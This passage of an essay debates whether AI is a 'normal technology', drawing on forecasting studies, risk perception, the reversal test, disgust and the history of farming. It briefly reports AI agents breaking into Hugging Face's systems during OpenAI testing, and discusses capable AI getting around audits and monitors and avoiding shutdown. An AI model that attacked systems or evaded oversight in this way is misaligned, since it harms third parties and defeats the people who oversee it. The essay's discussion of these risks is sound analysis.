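Some researchers accept that AI will change society greatly but deny that it calls for exceptional measures. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, and that it will spread through society as other general-purpose technologies did. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

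They expect this to take decades. A laboratory can invent a better method in a few months, but companies still have to build products from it, and people then have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came only when they redesigned their factories around production lines and reorganised the work.

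Where mistakes can do serious harm, safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is a good sign of sepsis but comes too late to be useful as a warning. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to keep hospitals and courts careful. They also distinguish between using AI and using it heavily. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

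Narayanan and Kapoor think that talk of superintelligence confuses intelligence with power. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools, and AI is one of those tools. So we should compare AI with people who are using AI, not with people working unaided. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Experiments in which AI persuades people to give to charity are weak evidence against the second prediction, they argue, because people often give willingly. They therefore see control as an engineering problem that people can manage with audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and limits on what each system may access. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of this work.

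They call the risk that a misaligned AI (one that acts against the intentions of its developer or user) causes a catastrophe "speculative", because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They also say that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk, and so no sound basis for putting a probability on it. Hanson cannot use this argument, because it rules out his comparison with past changes as firmly as it rules out assigning a 25% chance to doom.

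It can be reasonable to deny that AI risk has a reference class while predicting from history that AI will spread slowly, though the two may seem inconsistent. History contains many examples of technologies spreading through an economy and none of a technology ending humanity, so it is better evidence about how fast AI will spread than about whether AI will end humanity. But slow spread is reassuring only if a catastrophe could not happen until AI was widely used.

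Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of drastic limits. Governments would fund research on risks, require developers to report accidents, protect whistleblowers, and help hospitals and small firms secure their computers. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, the restriction of powerful AI to a few approved developers. They argue that it would be hard to enforce because the methods are widely known, and that it would make everyone depend on a handful of companies whose systems might all share one flaw. They favour transparency rules and safety regulation, so they support caution in the broad sense but oppose its most restrictive forms.

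### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project gave the strongest answer in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. If that happens, it argues, AI companies will be the most important adopters. They know how to use the newest models, face few restrictive rules, and don't need approval from bodies such as hospital committees. AI could then become superhuman before most of the economy had adopted it, so the slow rewiring of factories would be a poor guide.

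The group also thinks that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. In 2025 the operators of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, released an update that led it to call itself "MechaHitler". They took the chatbot down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions after it returned. Doctors also started using language models without waiting for hospitals to approve them. In one study that the group cites, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that these figures count anyone who uses AI at all, including a lawyer who asks it one question a month, though even one question can matter if a minister is asking about tariffs.

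Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the AI Futures Project about why self-driving cars took more than two decades to perfect. Narayanan and Kapoor say it was because nobody could safely let the cars learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It attributes the delay to how much data the software needed, and says future AIs may need less. One reader, who has taught people to ride motorcycles, doubted the comparison. He wrote that beginners make the right movements before anyone explains them, so much of the skill may come from evolution. If so, people have a head start that an AI would lack, and we cannot infer from teenagers how fast a machine could learn.

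The group illustrates the limits of control with a joke from computer security that a good password will protect you from everyone except a national intelligence service. Spy agencies use locks, but they also try to make sure that their own staff are loyal. The group accepts that audits and monitoring will work on weak systems and provide useful time with stronger ones, but expects a much more capable AI to get around them. It therefore wants researchers to learn how to build AIs that do not want to harm people.

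The group's best argument concerns "speculative" risk. In early March 2020, Tyler Cowen described two ways people were thinking about the new coronavirus. Some extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic. Others, whom he called base-raters, thought very bad scenarios were unlikely because the world rarely changes quickly. Cowen was not sure who was right, but said his own concerns were rising. The base-raters could have called a global pandemic speculative, since nobody had yet shown that the virus would spread elsewhere as it had in Wuhan. Waiting for proof would have been a mistake. The asteroid comparison supports the same conclusion. Nobody ignored YR4 when its chance of hitting Earth was 2%. Astronomers kept measuring it, and if the chance had risen, governments would have had several years to prepare.

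However, most of these replies depend on the group's prediction of rapid self-improvement, which it defends in separate forecasts. If AI improves slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about control too, as the group largely concedes. If it improves very fast, evidence about factories and hospitals is of little use in judging the danger. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this would not show that AI belongs with earlier technologies.

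### How the two views have fared in 2026

The economic figures so far support Narayanan and Kapoor and show no sudden collapse of office work. In spring 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson discussed their list of disruptions normal in the history of technology, such as financial bubbles, monopolies and early periods of poor safety. They replied in May in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. According to their summary, Thompson agreed with them about jobs. American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in occupations that seemed easy to automate.

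Slow adoption is a reason to expect gradual effects on jobs, but criminals can use AI in attacks without having to reorganise a company first. For misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan argue instead that defenders can use the same tools. For years, defenders have used freely available programs to find software flaws faster than any person could, and have then repaired their systems. Even so, Kapoor and Narayanan write that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They also think the best freely available models are only a few months behind the leading ones, so restricting access would give defenders little extra time.

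AI capabilities have advanced more as the AI Futures Project expected. Dickens recalls that in 2023 language models could write routine code, like an elaborate autocomplete, and that by March 2026 they could write whole applications without supervision. Amodei said in September that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. But this does not settle the dispute, because both sides expected a gradual start. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to do a gradually increasing share of AI research, and the AI Futures Project does not predict a sudden jump. It compares its forecast to Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher than the one beside it.

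*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a clearer test. A commenter reports that Narayanan said he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That would be a good test if both sides agreed beforehand on how many errors such an assistant could make. Otherwise, both sides can cite the agents of 2026 as evidence, one pointing to what they can do and the other to what they still get wrong.

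The events of 2026 challenge the claim that ordinary safeguards will catch dangerous systems early. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to behave well in unimportant settings before anyone trusts it with important ones. OpenAI did discover its agents' behaviour during testing, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during the test, so the setting was not as harmless as it looked. OpenAI also decided to release Astra despite its testers' uncertainty. Together, these events suggest that companies under competitive pressure do not always wait for the evidence the normal view relies on, though neither event shows that AI is beyond control.

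Kapoor and Narayanan's May essay also compares government measures by how "extraordinary" they are. A measure is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what others might do with their products, and bypasses the normal process of making laws. Anthropic's 14-day wait hardly raises these worries because the company chose it. The proposed permanent ban on superintelligence would restrict companies before any harm, but Congress would at least have to vote for it. The executive branch halted Claude Fable on its own. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology could therefore accept the wait and object to the halt.

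The two camps agree on a good deal. In November 2025 they published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman). Kapoor and his co-authors accept that nobody has solved alignment and that AIs should not control critical systems on their own. They want independent audits, openness from developers, and governments able to notice if a company is secretly letting AI improve itself. So even the best-known case for treating AI as normal does not support the strong reading of the objection, that people should resist caution in general.

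### Why worried and sceptical forecasters disagree

If people disagree because they have read different things, reading the same things and arguing about them should bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in spring 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Its 2022 tournament had revealed large differences between experts on particular dangers and people with good general forecasting records. The new study recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. All the worried participants were AI risk experts, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in forecasting competitions.

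When the institute asked both groups for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, the worried group's figure was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants read each other's arguments, discussed them at length, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither group moved far towards the other. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement could not be due to a lack of information or of contact with opposing views, since the study had supplied plenty of both.

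The participants also looked for events that would settle their disagreement, with disappointing results. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. This makes sense if each side already expects most of what will happen in the next few years and the two disagree about what comes later. A dramatic event such as the Hugging Face break-in may therefore change fewer minds than one would think.

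The study had 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed, so it doesn't show what experts or forecasters in general believe. The participants also made their forecasts more than three years ago, before AI agents could do much. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published in the journal Risk Analysis, is a version of the same study, not a new test with newer systems.

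The two figures can lead to different policies, but even the lower one could justify a delay. Suppose that a delay would halve the risk. By the inequality given earlier, someone who puts the risk at 20% should accept the delay if a catastrophe would be more than ten times as bad as the delay, while someone who puts it at 0.12% should require a ratio of about 1,700. Many people would say that extinction is worse than that, although a sceptic may also doubt that a delay would halve the risk.

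The groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. When the institute asked about a broader set of disasters over that period, including a collapse in population or in wellbeing, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. Many of the sceptics therefore thought that the danger was further away and that people would have longer to deal with it, not that AI was harmless because earlier technologies had been.

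## Whether a feeling of strangeness counts as evidence

Long discussion barely changed the views of either group of forecasters, so perhaps they differ partly in how strange these futures feel to them. A feeling can be evidence of danger if people have it more often when there is danger than when there isn't. Suppose that one new technology in ten is very harmful, and that people find 90% of the harmful ones strange but also 80% of the rest. If we learn that people find a technology strange, the chance that it is very harmful rises only from 10% to about 11%. If every major technology seemed strange beforehand, which is the objection's first premise, the feeling isn't evidence either way.

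This is a good argument about strangeness in general. But a future can feel strange because it is unfamiliar, repellent or unpredictable, and the feeling may be informative in some of these cases even if it is useless in others.

### Do people fear what is new?

Hanson thinks people fear big changes as such. If so, they should most want to restrict the technologies they find newest and least familiar. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues collected evidence on this from the 1970s onwards. In an early study, they asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business club and professional risk experts to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, X-rays and nuclear power. Participants also rated each hazard on nine scales, such as how new it was, whether people took the risk voluntarily, and whether it killed people one at a time or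 in large numbers. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30, while the experts ranked it 20th.

Slovic summarised this work in *Perception of risk* (1987), which also covered a larger set of 81 hazards. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, and he could reduce most of them to two factors. A hazard scored high on the first, "dread", if people dreaded it, could not control it, and believed that it might kill many people at once or that its risks and benefits fell on different people. The second, "unknown", covered hazards that were new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by scientists. Nuclear weapons scored very high on dread, and genetic engineering scored high on the unknown factor.

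The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. The unknown factor, which is closer to unfamiliarity, was a much weaker guide to what people wanted governments to do. When researchers repeated the original study with Americans almost 40 years later, the ranking of hazards had hardly changed, and dread had more influence than before.

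These findings count against the idea that people want to restrict things mainly because they are new, but they do not show that people dread the right things. Experts mostly judged risk by the number of deaths in a typical year, and by that measure the public worried far too much about nuclear power. But deaths in a typical year can understate a hazard that could kill millions of people once a century. Several parts of the dread factor, such as the number of people who could die at once, are also reasonable grounds for regulation. The AI risks that Amodei and others warn about would score high on nearly all of them.

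Slovic also found that people treat some accidents as signals. A train crash that kills many people causes little wider alarm, because everyone understands trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause widespread alarm, because people take it as a sign that nobody fully understands the system. This can be an overreaction or a sensible inference. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, but people worried about it because of what it suggested about later systems.

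### Do people who worry about AI distrust technology?

Surveys about AI suggest that general dislike of technology is at most a small part of the explanation. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, a 2025 Pew Research Center report, found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. But most respondents wanted AI to play at least a small part in forecasting the weather, detecting financial crime and developing medicines. Large majorities wanted it to play no part in advising people about their faith or judging whether two people could fall in love. People who simply feared the technology would not draw these distinctions.

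The age differences do not fit the theory well either. About six in ten adults under 30 thought that AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with about four in ten of those 65 and over. Younger people grew up with digital technology and use AI more, so the group more familiar with AI was more pessimistic on this question.

An earlier Pew report, from 2025, compared the public with about 1,000 AI experts. Of the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public. Yet 56% of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, close to the public's 58%. People who have made a career in AI are unlikely to distrust technology in general. The same is true of the company employees who signed the July 2026 letter.

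Some people may distrust AI companies more than AI itself. The psychologists Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway found that people who distrusted corporations had more negative attitudes towards AI. Their distrust could be a prejudice, but it could also be a judgement about whether companies under competitive pressure will be careful.

None of these figures settles the question. To test it properly, researchers would need to ask the same people about AI and other technologies, such as vaccines, solar panels and gene therapy, and check whether those who feared one feared them all. The November 2026 exit poll is even less useful because it grouped AI with data centres, which people also oppose over noise and electricity bills.

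### Status quo bias

People who have nothing against technology may still prefer the present state of things because it is the present state, which psychologists call status quo bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested for it in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988) by giving questionnaires to 486 students. In one question, students imagined that they had inherited money from a great-uncle and had to choose among shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some students could invest the whole sum as they liked. Others read that the great-uncle had already put much of it into one of the four investments and that switching would cost almost nothing.

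Of the students with a free choice, 32% picked municipal bonds. Of the 19 students who had inherited municipal bonds, nine (47%) kept them. Of those who had inherited another investment, only 21% switched to the bonds. All four investments were more popular when students already held them, but the difference was statistically significant only for municipal bonds. *Revisiting status quo bias* later repeated four of the original questions with more than 600 Americans and found the bias in three, including the one about investments.

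The bias was weaker in students who had a strong preference. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated from all their questions that making an option the status quo would raise its support from 50% to about 59%, and that an option with 39% support could narrowly win if it were made the status quo. So status quo bias can change the outcome of a close decision. It is a poor explanation of why someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% wants a delay, because for that person the decision is not close.

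It is also unclear which side of the AI dispute status quo bias favours. The status quo could mean the world as it is, without superintelligence, and people attached to that would want to slow AI development. It could also mean companies continuing to build more capable systems, as they will if nobody intervenes, and people attached to that would resist new laws.

### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord 2006) proposes a way to detect status quo bias. Its main example is a safe treatment that would make people more intelligent. Many people think the consequences would be bad overall, and most of them would also think it bad to make everybody slightly less intelligent. Together, these views imply that the present level of human intelligence is the best one, or at least that a small change in either direction would make things worse. That would be a surprising coincidence,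 because this is true of few possible levels. People who hold both views therefore need to explain why the present level is best. If they can't, we have reason to suspect the bias.

We can apply the test to the pace of AI development. Let *W*(*v*) be how well things go for the world if AI advances at speed *v*, and let *v*<sub>0</sub> be the present speed. Someone who opposes both acceleration and delay believes that

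*W*(*v*<sub>0</sub> + *δ*) < *W*(*v*<sub>0</sub>) and *W*(*v*<sub>0</sub> − *δ*) < *W*(*v*<sub>0</sub>)

for small changes *δ*. This is hard to believe without a special reason. Companies reached the present speed by competing for customers and investors, and nobody chose it because it suited society.

People who want AI slowed down pass the test, because they think a lower speed would be better and a higher one worse. People who want AI to go faster pass too. Bostrom and Ord allow that the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass for a similar reason. He opposes genetic enhancement because it gives parents too much control over their children, and he seems to think they already have too much. The test is hardest to pass for people who oppose every proposed delay but would be equally alarmed if a government offered to double the speed.

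Questions about how capable AI should be are more awkward for the cautious than questions about how fast it should advance. Many of them want companies to stop training more powerful models while everyone keeps using the existing ones, and hardly any want the existing ones deleted. Do they think the models of 2026 happen to be exactly as capable as AI should be?

One reply is that change is itself disruptive. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, but the United States might reasonably keep its units because switching would be expensive. Similarly, a hospital that now relies on a language model would lose a lot if it had to stop using it. This explains why someone might oppose a step back without thinking today's models ideal, but it is a weaker reason to oppose more capable models. Bostrom and Ord point out that the disruption of a transition happens once,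 while the benefits are permanent. A society could also reduce the disruption by moving more slowly. If clerical work disappears over 20 years rather than two, many clerks will retire before anyone has to retrain them. This reply therefore supports a slower pace better than a permanent stop.

A better reply appeals to risk. Suppose a further step in capability has a 90% chance of making the world better by one unit and a 10% chance of making it worse by 20 units. The step would probably improve the world, but its expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so it is better not to take it yet. A small step back would bring a modest and fairly certain loss, but no comparable danger. Someone who believes this can oppose both steps without bias.

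Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty includes unexpected benefits as well as unexpected losses. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen medicine, let alone literature, music or humour. Bostrom and Ord add that greater intelligence could help people deal with other threats, such as pandemics, so refusing it carries risks too. Objectors make much the same argument about AI.

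But two features of the example make it a poor guide to AI. Bostrom and Ord stipulate that the treatment is medically safe, whereas the dispute about AI is largely over whether the technology is safe. Also, the tribe's own members would become more intelligent. If the tribe had instead created a separate species with modern human intelligence, and that species had driven the tribe out, literature and music would have been little comfort to it.

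The test is less conclusive for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord note. A walker who stops at a random point in the hills is probably not within a metre of a summit but may well be within a kilometre of one. If he walks the whole kilometre, he may cross the summit and end up lower than he started. The change from today's models to superintelligence is very large, so the test is more useful for judging a 10% faster or slower pace of development. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the test has fewer useful applications than Bostrom and Ord believed, and that defenders of the status quo have another way to meet the burden it places on them.

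Bostrom and Ord offer a second version, the double reversal test, meant to account for transition costs and risk. In their story, a poison in the water supply will lower everyone's intelligence unless people take a treatment that permanently raises it by the same amount. They take it, and years later the poison begins to disappear, which will make everyone more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. It would be absurd to add fresh poison to prevent this. If people should welcome the higher level of intelligence at that point, they should have welcomed it from the start.

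We might imagine that an earthquake destroys chip factories and would halve the speed of AI progress, but the government can restore the speed by releasing a reserve of chips. A person who likes the present pace would want the chips released. When the factories reopen, progress will be faster than before the earthquake. If that person doesn't then want the government to take its chips back, he should have favoured a faster pace all along. This argument doesn't apply to cautious people, because they would keep the chips in reserve.

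### Disgust as a guide

In 2003 the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, worried that longer lives might be less worthwhile. It came close to applying the reversal test to this worry when it asked whether people already live too long. It did not want to shorten lives, but it also declined to call the present lifespan ideal, and Bostrom and Ord complain that it took the question no further. Its chairman, Leon Kass, had written the best-known defence of trusting a feeling that one cannot fully explain.

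Kass wrote *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997) soon after scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, and he wanted a ban on cloning people. He admits that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now accept some things that used to revolt them. But he holds that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. He says that nobody can give an argument adequate to the horror of incest or of eating human flesh, and that we do not think less of people who feel that horror but cannot justify it. He thinks we are more suspicious of someone who objects to incest only because of the genetic risks.

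Kass thinks cloning repels people because they perceive that it violates something they rightly value, such as the difference between having a child and manufacturing one, rather than because it is strange or new. Showing that earlier inventions also seemed strange therefore does not refute his argument.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2004), in *Hiding from Humanity*, rejects this use of disgust, though she does not want to keep emotions out of public life. In *Discussing Disgust*, an interview with Reason, she says that emotions contain thoughts about important matters. Anger contains the thought that someone has done harm, and the law needs it, as it needs compassion and fear for our safety. Disgust contains the thought that something will contaminate us. Metapsychology's review of the book explains that she draws on the psychologist Paul Rozin to separate disgust from a belief that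 something is dangerous. For example, people may refuse to drink from a glass that once held a cockroach, even after the glass is sterilised.

Nussbaum also thinks disgust has a terrible record. *Soundbite*, Sanchez's shorter version of the interview, quotes her as saying that people project their anxiety about being animals onto other groups, and that this has contributed to antisemitism, misogyny, the Hindu caste system and discrimination against gay people. People who felt such disgust often thought it expressed a deep moral truth. In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people. By 2021, 94% did. Many of those who disapproved in 1958 could have said, as Kass does, that their horror had a basis they could not fully put into arguments.

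In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, is closer to the question of new technology. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought that producing "test-tube babies" was against God's will. Kass himself argued against IVF in the early 1970s. After the first such baby, Louise Brown, was born healthy in England in 1978, 60% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of the procedure. In 2024, 82% called it morally acceptable. The pollsters asked different questions, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but opinion clearly became much more favourable.

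This is evidence that repugnance towards a reproductive technology can be unreliable, though Kass would not accept it as proof. He complains that films, jokes and familiar practices such as IVF have made people more accepting of cloning, and quotes a Dostoevsky character who says that people get used to everything. Whether the change of opinion was an improvement depends partly on whether people learned something that critics in 1969 did not know, by meeting healthy IVF children and loving parents, or simply stopped noticing what had troubled them.

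There is a sensible position between Kass and Nussbaum. *Ashamed of Shame, Disgusted with Disgust* (2004), a blog post about an interview with Nussbaum, argues that disgust is no worse than many other moral feelings. Disgust is a good starting point for public reasoning, as long as we go on to look for the reasons behind it. Someone repelled by the idea of a child whose closest friend is a chatbot can ask what is wrong with it. Perhaps the child will not learn to deal with people who disagree with her, or perhaps a company will profit from her loneliness. We can examine those reasons. If none of them holds up, the history of disgust gives us good grounds to distrust the revulsion that remains.

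The argument over disgust matters little to the main case for caution. People who expect AI to kill them are afraid for their safety, and Nussbaum accepts that fear as a basis for law. Disgust is more relevant to futures where AI works as its makers intend, such as the handover of human decisions that Mowshowitz opposes. Hanson's charge of "othering" resembles Nussbaum's point about projection. The charge would be fair against someone who hated AIs merely for being artificial, but not against someone who had evidence that a particular system was dangerous.

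### Keeping what exists

One can also defend a preference for the present without relying on revulsion. The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) that we have a reason to keep valuable things because they are the valuable things that exist. Suppose a museum could destroy a good painting and receive a slightly better one in exchange. Someone who cares only about the total amount of beauty in the world would accept. Cohen thought such a person treats paintings as mere containers for value, when the right response to a valuable thing is to cherish that particular thing.

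If the value of the existing thing is *E* and the value of its replacement is *N*, Cohen's view is that *N* > *E* is not enough to justify the exchange. The replacement must be better by some margin *k*:

*N* − *E* > *k*.

Cohen did not say how large *k* is, and he accepted that a big enough gain can outweigh it. He also did not want to preserve everything. He was a socialist, and he did not think an injustice deserved protection just because it existed.

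If Cohen was right, some of what looks like status quo bias is reasonable, as Jacob Nebel argued in the journal Ethics in 2015. Bostrom and Ord define the bias as an inappropriate preference for the status quo, which leaves room for an appropriate one. Someone who opposes both doubling and halving the size of an old village may be attached to that particular village without thinking its population is ideal. Cohen's argument can support protecting things that AI might replace, such as a craft, a language or the human species, but it can't support keeping AI research at its current speed, because nobody has that kind of attachment to the current speed.

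Cohen's argument is a serious answer to Barnett, who hopes that digital people will carry on what matters in human life. By Cohen's standard, replacing us with them would be a loss even if their lives were somewhat better than ours. But many uses of AI add something without replacing anything. Delay can also destroy existing valuable beings, because if a pause postpones a cure, some people will die who would otherwise have lived. Someone who accepts Cohen's argument therefore has to ask which existing things each course of action would destroy.

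### When familiar safeguards stop working

Unpredictability is the one kind of strangeness that seems to support caution directly. Most of what keeps people safe comes from trial and error. Laws, professional rules, building codes and ordinary habits survive because they worked in the conditions people have lived in so far. When those conditions change greatly, the safeguards may fail, and we cannot predict from experience which ones will.

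Engineers met this problem in the early twentieth century, when they built suspension bridges with ever lighter and narrower decks using rules that had worked for heavier ones. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940. Its designers had made it strong enough to withstand the steady push of a much stronger wind than any it met. That November, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, the deck began to twist and then broke apart. Older bridges had been heavy and stiff enough to resist this motion, so most engineers had not needed to think about it.

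Some social safeguards also depend on conditions that AI could change. Large crimes need many helpers, any of whom may refuse or tell the police. A general who plans a coup has to persuade thousands of soldiers to take part, but he would need fewer people's agreement if machines could do the soldiers' work. Courts trust recordings partly because good forgeries used to be difficult to make. Few legislators wrote these protections into law, because the limits of earlier technology already provided them.

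Bostrom and Ord use similar reasoning about the body. Evolution gives us some reason to trust a trait such as the ratio of heart size to body size, but only if our surroundings have not changed in ways that matter. A taste for sugar helped people when food was scarce and harms them now that chocolate bars are everywhere. Similarly, if a legal rule has worked well for a century, that is a reason to trust it only while the conditions that made it work continue.

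This argument explains why uncertainty might favour caution. If something already works fairly well because many parts fit together, an arbitrary change is more likely to damage it than improve it, just as a random change to a computer program is more likely to break it than fix it. Uncertainty alone does not favour caution, because an unpredictable change could turn out better or worse than expected.

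However, companies introduce products that people want, and people respond to new dangers with new safeguards, so the changes to society are not random. Earlier revolutions also broke old protections, and societies eventually replaced many of them. So the argument should persuade objectors only if AI removes protections faster than people can build new ones, or if one failure could be permanent. The argument is useful in practice because we can list the safeguards that depend on human labour or human speed, estimate how soon AI will weaken each one, and decide what might replace it. That comes much closer to the concrete reasons Hanson asks for than a general sense that the future is strange.

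### Growing used to a technology

Doubts about treating strangeness as evidence of danger also apply to treating familiarity as evidence of safety. In Slovic's early study, for example, the experts ranked X-rays as the seventh riskiest of the 30 hazards, while the League of Women Voters ranked them 22nd. Patients knew X-rays as an ordinary part of medicine. From the 1920s to the 1950s, many American shoe shops used X-ray machines to show children how well their new shoes fitted, and few parents thought this strange.

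Experts can grow used to danger too. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. This was not supposed to happen, but each time the shuttle came home safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In January 1986 the seals failed on a cold morning and all seven astronauts died.

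The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before the Challenger disaster. Even if the chance of disaster on each flight had been one in ten, there would have been about an 8% chance of 24 safe flights (0.9<sup>24</sup>), so the clean record was consistent with a very high risk. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. The damaged seals were better evidence than the safe landings, because engineers could see from them how a disaster could happen.

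Experience with a technology is much better evidence when it involves checking for harm. Doctors have been able to examine millions of IVF children, many of them now adults, and that is a far better reason to accept IVF than the fact that it no longer shocks people. People have used chatbots every day since late 2022, so we know a good deal about those chatbots. We can infer much less from that use about agents that can break into another company's computers. If such break-ins became common enough to stop making the news, they would be no safer.

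## What earlier technological revolutions cost, and who paid

Neither strangeness nor familiarity is a reliable guide to danger, so we can look at what earlier technologies did to people. The objection's third premise is that going ahead with past revolutions was right on balance. Few people would give up modern medicine to live as everyone did 12,000 years ago, but that comparison leaves out everyone who lived in between. Farming, printing and factory industry each went badly for many of them. We can measure the length of these bad periods in generations of 30 years.

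### Farming

People in the Middle East began to farm about 11,500 years ago, and people in China, Mexico and elsewhere later did so independently. The main benefit was that farmed land could feed many more people than the same land left wild. Women who no longer carried small children from camp to camp could also have babies closer together. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, estimates that the world's population rose from about 5 million in 8000 BC to 300 million in AD 1. Without the farmers' surplus food, there would have been no cities and probably no writing.

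The farmers seem to have been less healthy than foragers. Diamond argued this in a 1987 Discover magazine article, mostly from skeletons. In Greece and Turkey, he reported, men averaged about 5 feet 9 inches (175 cm) at the end of the last ice age and only 5 feet 3 inches (160 cm) by 3000 BC. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people took up intensive maize farming around AD 1150, the farmers' teeth had about 50% more enamel defects than those of earlier foragers. Their bones had about four times as many signs of anaemia and three times as many signs of infection. Rulers escaped some of this. Skeletons in the royal tombs at Mycenae, from about 1500 BC, are two or three inches taller than those of commoners.

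Such evidence is harder to interpret than it looks, because a disease marks the bones only of people who live with it for some time. In 1992 the anthropologist James Wood and three colleagues called this problem the osteological paradox. Suppose an infection strikes 100 people in each of two villages. In the first, 80 die within a week and the 20 survivors develop bone lesions. In the second, 20 die and 80 develop lesions. An archaeologist who dug up both cemeteries would find four times as many diseased skeletons in the second village, where more people survived the infection.

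The paradox is less of a problem for height, but height also depends on ancestry, and the farmers who spread across Europe had different ancestors from the foragers they met. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues tried to allow for this in a 2022 PNAS paper by comparing the heights of 167 ancient Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. Relative to earlier foragers, the first farmers were almost 4 cm shorter than expected, and people then grew taller again through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages. The sample is small for such a long period, and some of the differences could be due to chance, but this is still some of the best evidence that early farmers were worse fed or more often ill.

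In parts of Europe, incoming farmers also largely replaced the foragers. In Britain, where farming arrived around 4000 BC, nearly all the ancestry of the first farming population came from the European mainland. In Denmark the change took only a few generations, according to a 2024 study of ancient DNA in Nature. DNA can't show how much of this replacement was due to killing, new diseases, or farmers having more children.

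*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* puts the period of worse health and shorter lives at around ten thousand years, or more than 300 generations. The European height data suggest a shorter period. Farmers reached Greece by about 6500 BC, and the Iron Age began there about 5,500 years later, which is still more than 180 generations.

The Population Reference Bureau very roughly estimates that 93 billion people were born between 8000 BC and 1850, and 15 billion since. Most of the first group lived by farming, and few of them were much better off than foragers. The benefits that might justify farming, such as the antibiotics and central heating it eventually led to, came too late for most of the people who bore its hardships. Barnett could reply that most of those 93 billion people had lives worth living and would never have existed without farming. That defence instead counts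 the extra people as the benefit, and philosophers disagree about whether adding people makes the world better.

Farming is an odd precedent for a decision about AI, because nobody decided to adopt farming. People planted a little more each generation, and by the time the costs were clear, there were too many people to feed by hunting.

### Printing

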